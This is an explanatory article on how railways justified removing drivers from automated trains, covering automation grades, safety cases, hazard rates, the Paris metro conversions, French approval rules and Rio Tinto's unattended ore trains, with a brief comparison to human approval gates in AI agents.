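# What evidence has justified removing human operators from automated systems

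## What a train driver does, and what must replace it

Train automation transfers a driver's tasks to technical systems. Signalling sets and protects the route, computers accelerate and brake the train, and sensors watch the doors and the track. Metros began automating in the 1960s, at first with a driver still in the cab, and trains that need no staff aboard now carry passengers on more than 2,000 kilometres of metro line. Before staff could be removed, the equipment had to work and someone with the authority to decide had to accept evidence that the system was safe without them. Railways have a long record of what that evidence was, who judged it, what people still did afterwards and what went wrong. Developers of AI systems have begun to face the same decision about removing human operators.

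Many AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out multi-step work, such as writing and running code) have an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits its next action. That person is much like a driver in the cab of a self-driving train, who does little of the driving but can stop the train. Anyone who wants to remove that person must show that something else will catch the problems they would have caught.

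### The grades of automation

"Driverless" is an imprecise word, so the railway industry avoids it and instead specifies who is responsible for each task. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62267 splits the running of a train into twelve basic functions and defines each grade of automation (GoA) by which functions belong to staff and which to the system. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), includes the full function table in a supplement on passenger trains with no staff aboard. A slightly condensed version follows.

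| Function | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automatic | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe distance between trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerating and braking | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
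| Not hitting obstacles or people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Doors, the gap at the platform, safe conditions for starting | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting the train into and out of service, supervising its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling faults, fires, derailments and other emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-centre staff |

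"Staff" in the table means that staff are responsible for a task, though a note allows a technical system to carry it out. This distinction matters most at GoA2, semi-automatic operation, where the entry for accelerating and braking is "Staff" even though the train drives itself from station to station. A driver still sits in the cab, watches the track, works the doors, takes over if the automatic driving fails and deals with emergencies.

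GoA2 is further from GoA4 than one would expect from the numbering. At GoA2 the system handles only three of the table's twelve functions, namely route, separation and speed. Signalling engineers had already been mechanising these for a century, and they concern other trains and the layout of the line, on which the signalling system already has data. GoA3 adds driving and, much harder, watching the track. The driver leaves the cab, but an attendant stays aboard for emergencies and often for the doors. Only GoA4 also automates the doors in every case, the train's entry into service and the supervision of its condition.

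Even at GoA4, the highest grade, the last row of the table assigns emergencies to "system and/or staff" in a control centre. A GoA4 railway therefore still has people responsible for its trains, but they work away from the trains and look after many at once.

### An obstacle on the track

Handing over one of the driver's functions may mean replacing several jobs. If a trolley falls onto the rails in front of a GoA2 train, the driver sees it through the front window, brakes, finds out what it is, gets someone to clear it and drives on. The railway's designers don't need to think of these as separate jobs, because one person does them all in a couple of minutes.

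Without a driver, these tasks are split up, and ORR assigns detection and braking to the train. The train should detect anything that intrudes on its swept envelope, which is the space its body is about to pass through, and apply its own brakes, up to emergency force. The detection range must also increase with speed, because stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 139 metres from 60 km/h. A sensor with a range of 100 metres would therefore be enough at 30 km/h but not at 60 km/h.

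After the detection equipment has stopped a train, only someone authorised and competent to judge the matter should let it continue. That person first has to record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to proceed. ORR asks for the same record when the doors repeatedly fail to close and when somebody opens one without authority. It does not explain why the equipment may stop a train unaided but not release it. The reason is probably that a train released wrongly can kill someone, while a needless stop only delays the train by a few minutes.

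A person is the safeguard against the system's mistakes about obstacles on the track, but should not be able to overrule the door interlock. If a door or platform barrier is obstructed and the system cannot prove it closed and locked, ORR wants the train to stay immobile until the obstruction has gone. Neither the automation nor a person may override the interlock before then, which protects against human error.

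ORR does not rely very heavily on the sensors either. It requires obstacle detection only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which leaves a railway room to argue that fences and platform barriers keep the track clear enough. If a passenger presses a platform alarm while no train is at the platform, the next train must come in slowly, so that its detection system has time to stop it. After a break in unattended running of more than 24 hours, a train must first travel the entire line to check that it is clear, and this cannot be an unattended passenger train. If an empty unattended train makes the check, it must run slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle, normally below service speed. When controllers know or suspect that someone is on the track, unattended running there must stop. Together, these rules imply that ORR does not consider a sensor-equipped train at full speed a complete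 substitute for a line that people have checked and fenced.

### Work that is not in the table

The twelve functions omit some of what drivers do, because a person in the cab does it without being asked. ORR notes that drivers notice track defects, failing infrastructure and severe weather, and that they or other staff who are present can respond to how passengers behave. It suggests that on-train detection or cameras at critical places might fill the gap, but insists that the result be at least as good as with a driver. That condition is demanding because the railway must first work out what the driver was contributing.

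Much of the supplement is an attempt to specify what must replace the driver. Every carriage needs a two-way voice link to a controller, and the train must raise an alarm if any link fails. When an alarm sounds, the relevant camera picture should appear on the controller's screen at once. The system must detect slippery rails and its own derailment. At the terminus, a person or a system must check that nobody is still aboard before the train goes to a siding. The operator needs an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line, and it must be at least as effective as having staff on the train. If a train fails completely, a person must move it using an onboard console, remote control or a rescue train.

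A railway that removes its drivers takes on controllers' duties, recovery crews, inspection runs and a lot of record-keeping, though some of this existed before. A plan that counts only the driver jobs removed will miss the work that moved elsewhere. The tasks people do without being asked are the hardest to list, so ORR's list is probably still incomplete.

### Safety cases, assessors and hazard rates

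British law requires a railway that plans for GoA2 or higher to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. For the signalling and control electronics, the central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *EN 50129* (2026), the signalling electronics standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, defines a safety case as a "documented demonstration" that a product complies with its specified safety requirements.

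The stated environment limits how far an approval can be reused. CENELEC wants national railways to accept one another's approvals of generic products and generic applications, so that a supplier need not prove the same interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting routes) from scratch in every country. Each installation still needs its own safety case, because each line has its own platforms, tunnels and operating rules.

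An independent safety assessor is a body outside the project that checks the safety case and reports on it before approval. The assessor judges whether the system meets its safety requirements and whether it is fit for its purpose, because a system can meet requirements that were badly chosen. CENELEC defines independence as freedom from involvement in the same "intellectual, commercial or management entity", which appears to exclude an outside consultant who helped to devise the design. A separate safety authority, usually a public regulator, then authorises operation. The CENELEC standard deliberately leaves the authority's procedure open.

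Safety requirements are often numerical. A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, such as a train moving when it should be stationary, and the tolerable hazard rate is the highest frequency, usually per hour of operation, at which a railway may let that condition arise. CENELEC's *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* (2001), since superseded, explains most plainly who does what. The railway identifies the hazards and sets a tolerable rate for each. The supplier then works out what could cause each hazard and divides the permitted rate among the parts of the system. The safety authority must approve both analyses.

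In the report's level-crossing example, the warnings to road users may fail undetected at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The lights and the barriers may each fail undetected seventy times as often, at 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, because a road user loses all warning only if both fail together. This calculation holds only if they fail independently, so the analyst has to check for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or software error.

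Each band of hazard rates corresponds to a safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and each level has its own requirements for how engineers design, check and document the equipment. Level 4, the highest, corresponds to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one failure in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous running, so no trial could last long enough to demonstrate that equipment meets it.

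Roger Short, a retired signalling engineer, examines the basis for the figure in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019). He recalls that the link between the level 4 design rules and such low failure rates began as expert opinion. The committees believed that equipment built to those rules would be that safe, but they had far too little operating experience to prove it. The difficulty lies mainly in design and software errors. Engineers can estimate a component's wear, but the standards treat the frequency of design errors as impossible to quantify, and control those errors through rules for the development process.

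Short then tried to check the opinion against decades of service. He added up about 710 million operating hours for four types of interlocking and for on-board units of the European train control system, with no known accident caused by a dangerous failure of the equipment. Zero accidents do not mean zero risk, so he assumed one, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. But level 4 limits the rate of dangerous failures, and most of those cause no accident. To estimate the share that do, he used cases of trains passing red signals in Britain, where about one in 500 of those that could have caused an accident did. If signalling failures lead to accidents about as often, the dangerous failure rate is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, well short of level 4. With generous but plausible guesses for all the equipment he could not count, the estimate improves to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the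 level 4 band.

Short calls that last number a conjecture. His exercise shows that the strictest number in railway signalling is a design target. Regulators have accepted it largely because of how the equipment was built and who checked it, and the service record came later. The exercise does not show that the equipment is unsafe, and the absence of accidents over so many hours is itself strong evidence of safety.

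### Three tests of acceptability

A hazard rate or risk estimate has to be judged against a criterion. CENELEC leaves that criterion to national and European law, and its methods standard, *EN 50126-2* (2017), describes several ways of setting it. In practice, these are comparing the new system with the old one, weighing the cost of further safety, or applying a fixed limit.

Comparing the new system with existing ones is the most intuitive approach. In French practice the new system must be *globalement au moins équivalent*, at least equivalent overall, and railways can use the record of existing systems to derive hazard rates for new ones. ORR applies the same approach to unattended trains. According to a page on its consultation about the principles, such a train must at minimum be capable of the same level of safety as one with a human driver. ORR compares the whole digital system with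 a whole railway of drivers and signallers, so an automated line that is somewhat slower to spot a passenger in distress could in principle make up for it by never running a red signal.

Comparing an automated system with a driver requires a human baseline, a measurement of how well drivers do the job now. Railways have a baseline for obeying stop signals because they count signals passed at danger. It would be much harder to establish how often drivers notice a buckled rail in time. The standard an automated system must match also rises as train protection makes human drivers safer.

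A second approach is to ask whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which British engineers call ALARP. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes a procedure that starts with a matrix of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Risks in green cells are acceptable and those in red cells are not. For risks in the yellow cells between them, the railway has to consider reducing the risk, but usually need not spend more than the safety gained is worth. Pricing that gain requires an agreed value for a life. *Safety Risk Management*, from Britain's rail safety and standards body, RSSB, recommends multiplying the "value of preventing a fatality", which RSSB updates every year, by the reduction in risk expected from a measure. If the value were £2 million, for example, a sensor that prevented one death every ten years on average would be worth £200,000 a year, and a railway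 could decline to fit one that cost much more.

ALARP can be stricter than a comparison with driven trains, because it requires a cheap extra sensor even on an unattended train that is already safer than a driven one. It can also be more lenient, because it allows a known hazard to remain when the remedy is too expensive. Van Veen points out a simpler weakness in the matrix, which is that its users choose the values along its margins themselves.

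A fixed target removes the need for both the comparison and the price. One version, minimum endogenous mortality, limits the risk to any individual. Another is the European Union's set of harmonised design targets, which Global Railway Review describes as upper limits on technical failure rates where a failure could have critical or catastrophic consequences. The design targets have the appeal of being the same for everybody, but they apply only to hazards that arise purely from technical failure, which excludes a controller releasing a train too early. In CENELEC's scheme, human operators and their actions lie outside the "technical system", and the supplier passes on its assumptions about them as conditions of use. A railway can therefore buy equipment that meets every numerical target and still have to make most of its argument, which concerns what the people in the control centre will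 do.

Regulators mix these tests. ORR asks for equivalence with a driver overall and for what is reasonably practicable in detecting obstacles, while the standards it cites for the electronics use target rates. This seems sensible, since each test covers something the others leave out. But a claim that a system is "proven safe" is hard to interpret without knowing which test it passed.

### From the 1960s to the present

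Semi-automatic running came first by about two decades. Barcelona fitted automatic driving to an existing metro line in 1960 and 1961. London tried it on a stretch of the Central line from 1964, then built the Victoria line around it. When that line opened in 1968, its trains ran automatically between stations with an operator in every cab. Airport shuttles were the first to carry passengers with no staff at all, starting in 1971 at Tampa, Florida, on short tracks that other people could not easily get onto.

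The first driverless metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Railway Technology. Lille in northern France followed in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987. ORR notes that its designers made it capable of running unattended, yet nearly forty years later it still runs at GoA3, with a member of staff on each train.

Unattended (GoA4) metro grew slowly for a long time and then very fast. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), published by UITP, the international association of public transport operators and authorities, records 205 kilometres in 2000 and 2,279 kilometres in 60 urban areas at the end of 2023. The total grew by 75% between 2020 and 2023. About two-thirds of the 2023 length is in the Asia-Pacific region. Riyadh has since opened six unattended lines totalling about 176 kilometres.

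In UITP's count, GoA4 lines made up 11% of the world's metro length and 14% of its lines, so the great majority of metros still have a driver or an attendant aboard. When ORR consulted on its principles, unattended trains in Britain were mainly the airport shuttles at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted. ORR wrote them for GoA4 anyway, reasoning that a railway planning a lower grade could use the most complex case to work out what it would have to consider. Glasgow's Subway, which dates from the nineteenth century and ran for most of its life with drivers in full control, has introduced new trains, signalling, platform barriers and a control centre intended to let it run unattended.

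## The Paris metro: one line built without drivers, two converted

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, first experimented with automatic driving in 1952. By 1979, according to RATP's *Métro automatique* (2025), 90% of the network had it, with staff still aboard, a level of automation now called GoA2. RATP went no further until 1998, when it opened Line 14, a new line without drivers. It converted the old Line 1 in 2011 and 2012, and finished converting Line 4 in January 2024. Line 14 supplied much of the evidence for the two conversions.

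### Line 14: a closed line and a proved program

Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* describes Line 14 at its opening on 15 October 1998, when 19 trains served seven stations on 7.2 kilometres of track. The trains could run 85 seconds apart. Doors along the platform edge separated passengers from the track, and cameras and intercoms connected the trains and stations to a control centre.

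Platform doors make the automation's task much simpler. A driver watching for people on the track must pick out a person in poor light, guess whether they will get clear, and brake in time. Doors that keep people off the track make most of this unnecessary. RATP built Line 14 from scratch, so it could design the doors, stations and trains together. The line also never had to share its track with passenger trains that had drivers.

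Much of the remaining risk lay in the software, which had to work out where each train was, how far it could go and when to brake. RATP already had reason to doubt that testing would find every dangerous error in such a program. In the 1980s it had prepared a computerised train protection system, SACEM, for the RER A commuter line. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that engineers translated the finished code into a mathematical model, found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989. RATP decided to use such methods systematically. On Line 14, engineers did the mathematics while they wrote the program, so that they would not have to look for errors afterwards.

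Line 14's engineers used the B method, devised by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers using the method begin with an abstract model of the program, made up of variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, a statement about the variables that must always be true. For each operation, they must prove that if the invariant holds beforehand, it still holds afterwards. Each statement that needs proving is called a proof obligation. They then rewrite the model in more and more detail, proving at every stage that the new version does only what the previous one allowed, until a tool can translate it into an ordinary programming language, which for Line 14 was Ada.

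A simplified example shows what a proof obligation is like. Let x be the position of the front of a train, v its speed, a the rate at which it can be relied on to brake, and L a fixed point that it must not pass. The stopping distance is v²/2a, as before, so the invariant is

x + v²/2a ≤ L.

Suppose the program makes a decision every t seconds, and either applies the brakes or lets the train accelerate at a rate of up to p. If it brakes, the train moves forward by vt − at²/2 and its speed falls to v − at. Substituting these values leaves x + v²/2a unchanged, so the invariant survives. If the program permits acceleration, the proof fails unless the program has first checked that

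x + vt + pt²/2 + (v + pt)²/2a ≤ L.

A programmer who forgot the check could not complete the proof, even if the train had stopped correctly in every test. Unlike a test, which covers one sequence of events, the proof covers every position and speed that the model allows. The proof is valuable because no trial could last long enough to demonstrate the required failure rate.

The real program was far larger, with more than 110,000 lines of B models, from which the tools produced 86,000 lines of Ada. Bonvoisin gives a figure of 150,000 lines of Ada, perhaps because he counts different parts or versions of the software. The program had about 27,800 proof obligations. A computer proved most of them, and engineers guided it through the rest. Engineers who worked with the method reported that nobody found a bug in the proved software afterwards, in testing or in service. They had an interest in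 saying so, but the result is still impressive for a program of that size.

The proof shows that the code meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The stopping distance in the example depends on the braking rate a. If wet rails reduce a from 1 to 0.7 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 60 km/h needs about 198 metres to stop instead of 139, so it could pass L even though the proof contains no mistake. A faulty position sensor that gives the program a wrong value for x could have the same effect.

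Line 14 ran underground, where rain doesn't reach the rails, but part of Line 1 is in the open air. RATP based the specification for Line 1's control system on Line 14's and added two functions, one of which dealt with reduced grip on the open-air section (Churchill, 2012, *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*). Further proof about the Line 14 program would not have revealed the need for this function, because someone had to notice that conditions on Line 1 were different.

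The proof also covered only the vital software, the part whose failure could cause an accident. RATP needed other evidence for the processors that ran this software, the doors and brakes, and the decisions of people in the control centre.

### Line 1: making an old line resemble the new one

In 2002 RATP's board received a paper arguing that unattended running worked and that the company should consider it for an existing line, according to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1*. A feasibility study begun in January 2003 had concluded by December that a conversion would be technically difficult but possible, and worth the money. The board approved the project on 30 April 2004, and the regional transport authority followed in December. According to Churchill, who directed the project after running Line 14, no network had attempted such a conversion without interrupting traffic.

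RATP chose to convert Line 1, its oldest and busiest line, which opened in 1900 and carried about 750,000 passengers a day by the time of the conversion. Almost all its equipment was due for replacement, except for trains dating from 1997, which could move to Line 4. RATP's motives were mostly operational. Churchill lists the main advantages of automation as flexible service, higher speed and reliability. People on the track and obstructed train doors caused 72% of the line's delays, and platform doors would reduce both. They would also prevent falls and suicides. Unsafe driving was not RATP's reason for automating, but RATP had to show that removing the drivers would not make the line less safe.

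For much of the equipment, RATP could rely on Line 14, which had been running for more than a decade when Line 1's first automatic trains entered service. It based the new trains' driverless functions on those already in use on Line 14. Siemens again developed the control software in B. ClearSy, a French company that specialises in safety software, carried out what it calls a "second look", critically rereading the B models, the Ada code and the accompanying documents. The main weakness of a proof is that the specification it relies on may be wrong, and a person reading that specification may notice the mistake.

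Line 14 provided much less evidence about fitting platform doors in century-old stations. RATP chose doors about half the usual height, which would be easier to fit. The Japanese versions were only 1.1 to 1.2 metres high, and nobody sold what RATP wanted. In early 2006 it installed three designs, each 1.5 metres high, on platforms at two Line 13 stations and tried them for several months before going ahead on Line 1. The first doors on Line 1 were installed at Bérault in March 2009 and the last at Bastille in April 2011.

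The doors introduced a hazard of their own. On a curved platform there is a gap between the train and the platform edge, so a passenger could fall into it, or end up trapped between the closed train doors and the closed platform doors. Churchill notes that on an ordinary line the driver's vigilance covers both risks. RATP had to replace that vigilance with several separate devices:

- a step with rubber teeth, 20 centimetres below the platform edge, to limit falls
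- a bar on the track side that a trapped person could use to unlock the platform doors, wherever the space exceeded a set width
- laser sensors to detect anyone in the largest gaps, such as those at the ends of the Bastille platforms

The authorities required a separate safety analysis for Bastille station because of its tight curves and differences in height. Platform doors greatly simplify the track environment, but they move some of the difficulty to the platform edge, where designers have to deal with it station by station.

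The other substitute for the driver was the new control centre. Every carriage had cameras, and when a passenger used an alarm, the centre received the picture from that carriage. If the train was moving, it would continue to the next station, probably because staff could help more easily there. RATP also stationed mobile teams every four or five stations, at least in the short term, to help trains in trouble. It kept lineside signals so that staff could still drive trains manually in degraded mode. Agreements with the unions let the line's roughly 250 drivers move to other lines, retire once the conversion was complete, or retrain for jobs in the stations and the control centre.

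### Driven and driverless trains on the same track

RATP had to keep trains running while it converted Line 1, so the change took place in two transitional periods. In the first, all trains had drivers while RATP added platform doors. In the second, from November 2011 to the end of 2012, trains with drivers shared the line with automatic trains. Neither Line 14 nor the finished Line 1 would operate under these transitional conditions, so evidence that each was safe did not show that the transition would be safe.

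The first difficulty was stopping the trains in the right place. The old trains needed antennae to open the platform doors, and their automatic driving was less accurate than the new system. RATP staff went to London to see how the Jubilee line managed with manual driving and came back reassured. Rail Engineer reports that RATP achieved an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If that means one misplaced stop in 10,000, a train calling at all 25 stations would have made one about every 400 trips. That rate was acceptable with a driver aboard to correct the error.

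Automatic trains put staff on the track in more danger, because a driver who saw a colleague could brake or sound the horn. Staff had to walk on the track mainly around the termini. RATP reserved certain tracks for the automatic trains and divided each terminus into red zones, which staff could not enter, and green zones, which they could, rather than rely on the trains to react as a driver would. The rules for these zones changed as the number of driven trains fell. RATP was again protecting people by simplifying the environment, but with rules instead of a physical barrier.

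There were also two signalling systems, because Siemens had to install the new one over the old. Drivers obeyed coloured lights beside the track, while automatic trains received their limits by radio. The new system could divide the track into shorter sections, so an automatic train might sometimes be able to move forward safely when the light ahead was still red. While both kinds of train were running, automatic trains still stopped at red signals. This rule probably reduced capacity somewhat, but it let drivers and controllers interpret a red signal the same way for both kinds of train. Trains in the mixed fleet ran 105 seconds apart, and RATP expected 85 seconds once they were all automatic. After that, the signals would show a blue light to automatic trains.

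RATP tested as much as it could before the automatic trains carried passengers. It tested equipment in the factory and on a railway test ring at Valenciennes in northern France. It also fitted an old train with the new controls and used it at night to check that the two signalling systems could work together. From July 2011 it ran the new trains automatically and empty in the daytime, between driven trains carrying passengers. This tested how the two kinds of train behaved together in ordinary traffic, which was the new part of the transition. Certifer, a French railway certification body, took part in the process. The main approval came in September 2011 and the final one in November, and eight automatic trains then began carrying passengers.

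Soon after the trains began carrying passengers, faults appeared that had not shown up when they ran empty. Rail Engineer mentions technical hitches, mainly in the on-board systems, that took about two weeks to resolve. A busier test followed on 9 January 2012, when a shutdown on RER A sent its passengers to Line 1, which carried a million people that day.

Line 1 had strong kinds of evidence behind it, including proved software, a long record on a similar line and tests in real traffic. The amount of evidence is harder to judge. Rail Engineer based its account on an interview with Churchill, so the two descriptions are not independent, and neither gives the number of faults during the empty running or any measured rate comparing the automatic trains with drivers.

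### Line 4 and Line 13

RATP and the transport authority decided to convert Line 4 in 2013, soon after finishing Line 1. Metro Rail Today reports that Siemens won the contract for the control system in 2015 and that the line moved to a new control centre in 2020. Controllers could therefore get used to the centre while every train still had a driver.

Trial runs began in mid-June 2022 under an RATP supervisor, according to RATP (2024). From September, four automatic trains carried passengers among the driven ones, and RATP replaced the rest over the next sixteen months. All the trains in service were automatic from January 2024, according to *Metro* by Île-de-France Mobilités, the region's transport authority. Starting with supervised trials and then only four unsupervised trains limited how many passengers an undiscovered fault could affect at first.

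Experience with Line 1 did not make the Line 4 conversion faster. Line 1 took a little over eight years from the board's approval to full automation, and Line 4 took about ten from the decision. One complication was that Line 4 had 52 trains of three types, whereas Line 1 had a single new fleet. According to Metro Rail Today, the control system had to give each type the specific commands it needed. Engineers could not assume that a result from one type applied to the others. For example, if two trains brake differently, they have different values of a in the earlier calculation.

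Line 13 will be the next conversion. STRMTG's *Activity Report 2025*, from the French state's technical service for the safety of ropeways and guided transport, puts its automation at around 2035. From 2027 the line will receive a new type of train, the MF19, which drivers will operate at first, whereas Line 1's new trains came without cabs. RATP should therefore have several years' experience with the trains' doors, brakes and passenger equipment before it removes the drivers. It will still need a trial of automatic running, because manual driving will reveal little about the software that will replace the drivers.

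### The French approval procedure

RATP needed outside approval to put any of these trains into service. The current rules are in the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), a government decree on the safety of guided public transport, last amended in April 2025. The decree came after Line 1's conversion but applied to Line 4's. It applies the French test of overall equivalence to new and modified systems, and its procedure mostly sets out who must be convinced that a system passes.

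The applicant, which is the transport authority or a representative it appoints, submits a preliminary safety file before work begins and a full safety file before the line or train enters service. The safety file is the French counterpart of a safety case.

The applicant must also appoint an independent safety assessor, called an *organisme qualifié* (qualified organisation), to evaluate the design, construction and planned operation, visiting the site if necessary. The organisation must be competent in each technical field the project involves, such as infrastructure, signalling or rolling stock, or bring in others that are. It must be independent of the project's owner, lead designer, builder and operator. A named person within the organisation signs the safety report.

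Applicants choose their own assessor and could pick a lenient one, so the decree limits the choice to assessors approved by the director of STRMTG or accredited by the national accreditation body. Approval lasts five years, and to get it an organisation has to show relevant experience, insurance and the means to be objective. If the director does not answer an application within four months, it counts as refused. The director can withdraw approval from an organisation that no longer meets the conditions, and in an emergency can suspend it at once for up to two months.

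STRMTG then examines the files, and the prefect, the state's representative in the area, decides whether to authorise service. The assessor and STRMTG provide technical judgement, but the prefect is responsible for the decision. The prefect can also be involved after an accident. When two trams collided in a Strasbourg tunnel in January 2025, STRMTG drew up corrective measures before it proposed that the prefect allow trams back into the tunnel the following month.

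The prefect's order approving Line 4's southern extension, from Mairie de Montrouge to Bagneux, is public. It dates from December 2021, and the extension opened in January 2022. Under the decree, the applicant had to make the safety argument for the new section, and an assessor had to evaluate it, before the prefect issued the order. Trains on Line 4 still had drivers when the extension opened, and the first automatic trains did not carry passengers until September 2022. Permission to open the extension was therefore separate from permission to run without drivers. An approval covers only the change described in the file, so any argument for removing drivers needs its own evidence.

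The procedure depends on a small number of specialists. STRMTG's director, Daniel Pfeiffer, writes in its activity report that few organisations hold its approval and that most are small. STRMTG has about 124 staff for the whole country, many of whom work on ski lifts, and its organisation chart lists three people in the group for automatic control systems. These three do not have to repeat the supplier's work, because the assessor has already examined it, but they cannot look closely at many projects at once.

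The 2025 amendments gave assessors at least eight working days to write their report after receiving the final documents. They also require applicants to submit any amended documents at least fifteen days before the end of the state's review. These rules suggest that files had been arriving late. Eight working days would be far too little for an assessor seeing a metro's control system for the first time, so the safeguard only works if the assessor has followed the project from early on. The amendments also removed the safety definition file from automation projects to simplify the procedure.

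Deadlines can also affect what has to be settled before service begins. When Besançon and Montpellier introduced new trams in 2025, tight schedules led the parties to postpone some issues that they judged did not need to keep the trams from running. The state asked for a further safety file later. Postponing issues is reasonable if that judgement is right, but a fixed opening date gives everybody a reason to decide that an issue can wait.

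### When the software changes

A safety file describes one version of a system, but operators usually change the software after approval to correct faults, improve punctuality and adapt to new trains. A proof also applies to only one version, so engineers who edit a proved program have to prove the affected parts again.

In June 2025 STRMTG told metro and tram operators what the state expects when they modify driving software. Its presentation, *Attendus des services de l'Etat sur les modifications d'automatisme de conduite* (2025), refers to numerous changes on metro lines in Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Lille and elsewhere, many of them soon after a system entered service. Experience had shown that new automation could affect how reliably trains ran, and that this could in turn affect safety. For example, passengers on a stopped train can force the doors and walk along the track.

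STRMTG sorts changes into four classes, and the review becomes more demanding with each one.

| Change | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|
| No effect on safety, in equipment or functions that have no safety role | An entry in the annual report, or a separate notice, depending on the change |
| No effect on safety, in equipment or functions that do have a safety role | A notice to the state and a second look |
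| An effect on safety, but not a substantial change | A file of intent with the second reviewer's opinion, which the state takes two months to examine |
| A substantial change | The preliminary safety file and the safety file, which usually take five months to examine |

The second look is a review by someone who did not make the change. The reviewer may come from inside or outside the operator, but their competence and independence must be justified in a file of intent.

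A change is substantial if it alters the safety demonstration in the approved file. If an old system has no such file, a change is substantial if it noticeably alters the safety functions or requires new technology. The number of lines of code changed doesn't matter. Suppose the approved demonstration that trains will stop in time is based on their always being able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. Changing that figure to 1.2 would probably be substantial, because the state approved a demonstration based on 1. A complete rewrite of the program that displays the next station would probably need only an entry in the annual report.

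The file of intent is for changes between these extremes. In it, the operator must list every technical difference from the existing system, show that safety does not get worse, and explain why the change is not substantial. The file also describes the tests, any new risks, and what the operator will do after installation, such as periodically reviewing the modified system's performance. If the state disagrees with the classification, the operator must go through the full procedure.

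This arrangement avoids repeating a five-month review for each correction. Such repeated reviews might discourage operators from fixing faults at all. Its weakness is in the first two classes, where the operator decides that a change has no effect on safety. If the function is safety-related, a second reviewer may catch a mistaken decision. But if the operator also wrongly believes that the function has no safety role, the state may first learn of the change from an annual report, months after trains began running with it.

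## Rio Tinto's ore trains: removing drivers on an open railway

The Paris metro could run without drivers partly because tunnels and platform doors kept people off the track. The mining company Rio Tinto removed the drivers from a railway that has neither. Its trains carry iron ore from 16 mines to four port terminals in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. People and animals can get onto the 1,700 kilometres of track, and public roads cross it at level crossings. A typical train has three diesel locomotives and 240 wagons and is about 2.4 kilometres long. Since the end of 2018, most of these trains have run with nobody aboard, supervised by controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

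### What replaced the driver's eyes

*Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, describes AutoHaul, the system Hitachi Rail developed with Rio Tinto. It adds automatic driving to level 2 of the European Train Control System. At this level, a train receives a movement authority (permission to travel as far as a stated point) by radio. Software drives the train, and separate protection equipment brakes it if it is about to pass that point. This fairly conventional signalling keeps trains apart without anyone having to look ahead.

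Signalling cannot keep a truck off a level crossing. Rio Tinto has 57 public crossings with automatic warnings, 47 of them in AutoHaul territory, according to *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022). Hughes, one of the company's signalling engineers, notes that a driver who sees a vehicle on a crossing will try to intervene but rarely succeeds. The human baseline for preventing these collisions was therefore low. A loaded train needs more than 700 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 42 seconds at 60 km/h, so a driver would have to see the vehicle from a long way off, possibly at night, and brake at once.

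Rio Tinto replaced the driver's lookout with sensors at the crossing instead of on the train. Lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, scan the area between the barriers. If something stays there too long, the system stops the approaching train. A sensor at the crossing can detect a stranded truck while the train is still kilometres away, long before a driver could see it. Two cameras, one on each side, show the obstruction to a controller in Perth, and streetlights come on to improve the view. Other equipment checks that the warning lights work, the barriers move properly and road users get enough warning.

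Hughes acknowledged that by 2022 the detector had had "no true success", because it had never been needed to prevent a collision. It had stopped a train about 55 metres short of a crossing where a truck had stayed too long. That is a thin margin for a train that needs 700 metres to stop, unless that was the intended stopping point. In another case, a vehicle drove around the barriers and the train braked automatically. These events show that the system can detect an obstacle and brake the train, but they are too few to show how often it would fail.

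Even with better scanners, the detector could not prevent a collision if a vehicle drove onto the crossing just as the train arrived, because the train would have no time to stop. False alarms are another difficulty. Hughes lists wildlife, vegetation, dust, low sun, maintenance workers, trains on the next track and the reflective barriers as challenges for the lidar. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of such equipment, includes minimal delay to trains among the requirements for a good detector. Engineers can make a scanner ignore more dust and birds, but it may then miss a real obstacle. Hughes also planned to move to components with a safety integrity level, which suggests that some of the existing ones had none.

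On most of the railway, between the crossings, nothing replaced the driver's view of the track ahead. AutoHaul stops a train after detecting a collision, but in 2022 Rio Tinto was still "seeking to add a forward-looking capability", as a supplier put it in Railway Age's *Supply Side*. Running trains without that view was defensible because few people go near the track, the trains carry no passengers, and a driver could seldom have stopped in time anyway, but it would be much harder to defend on a busy line.

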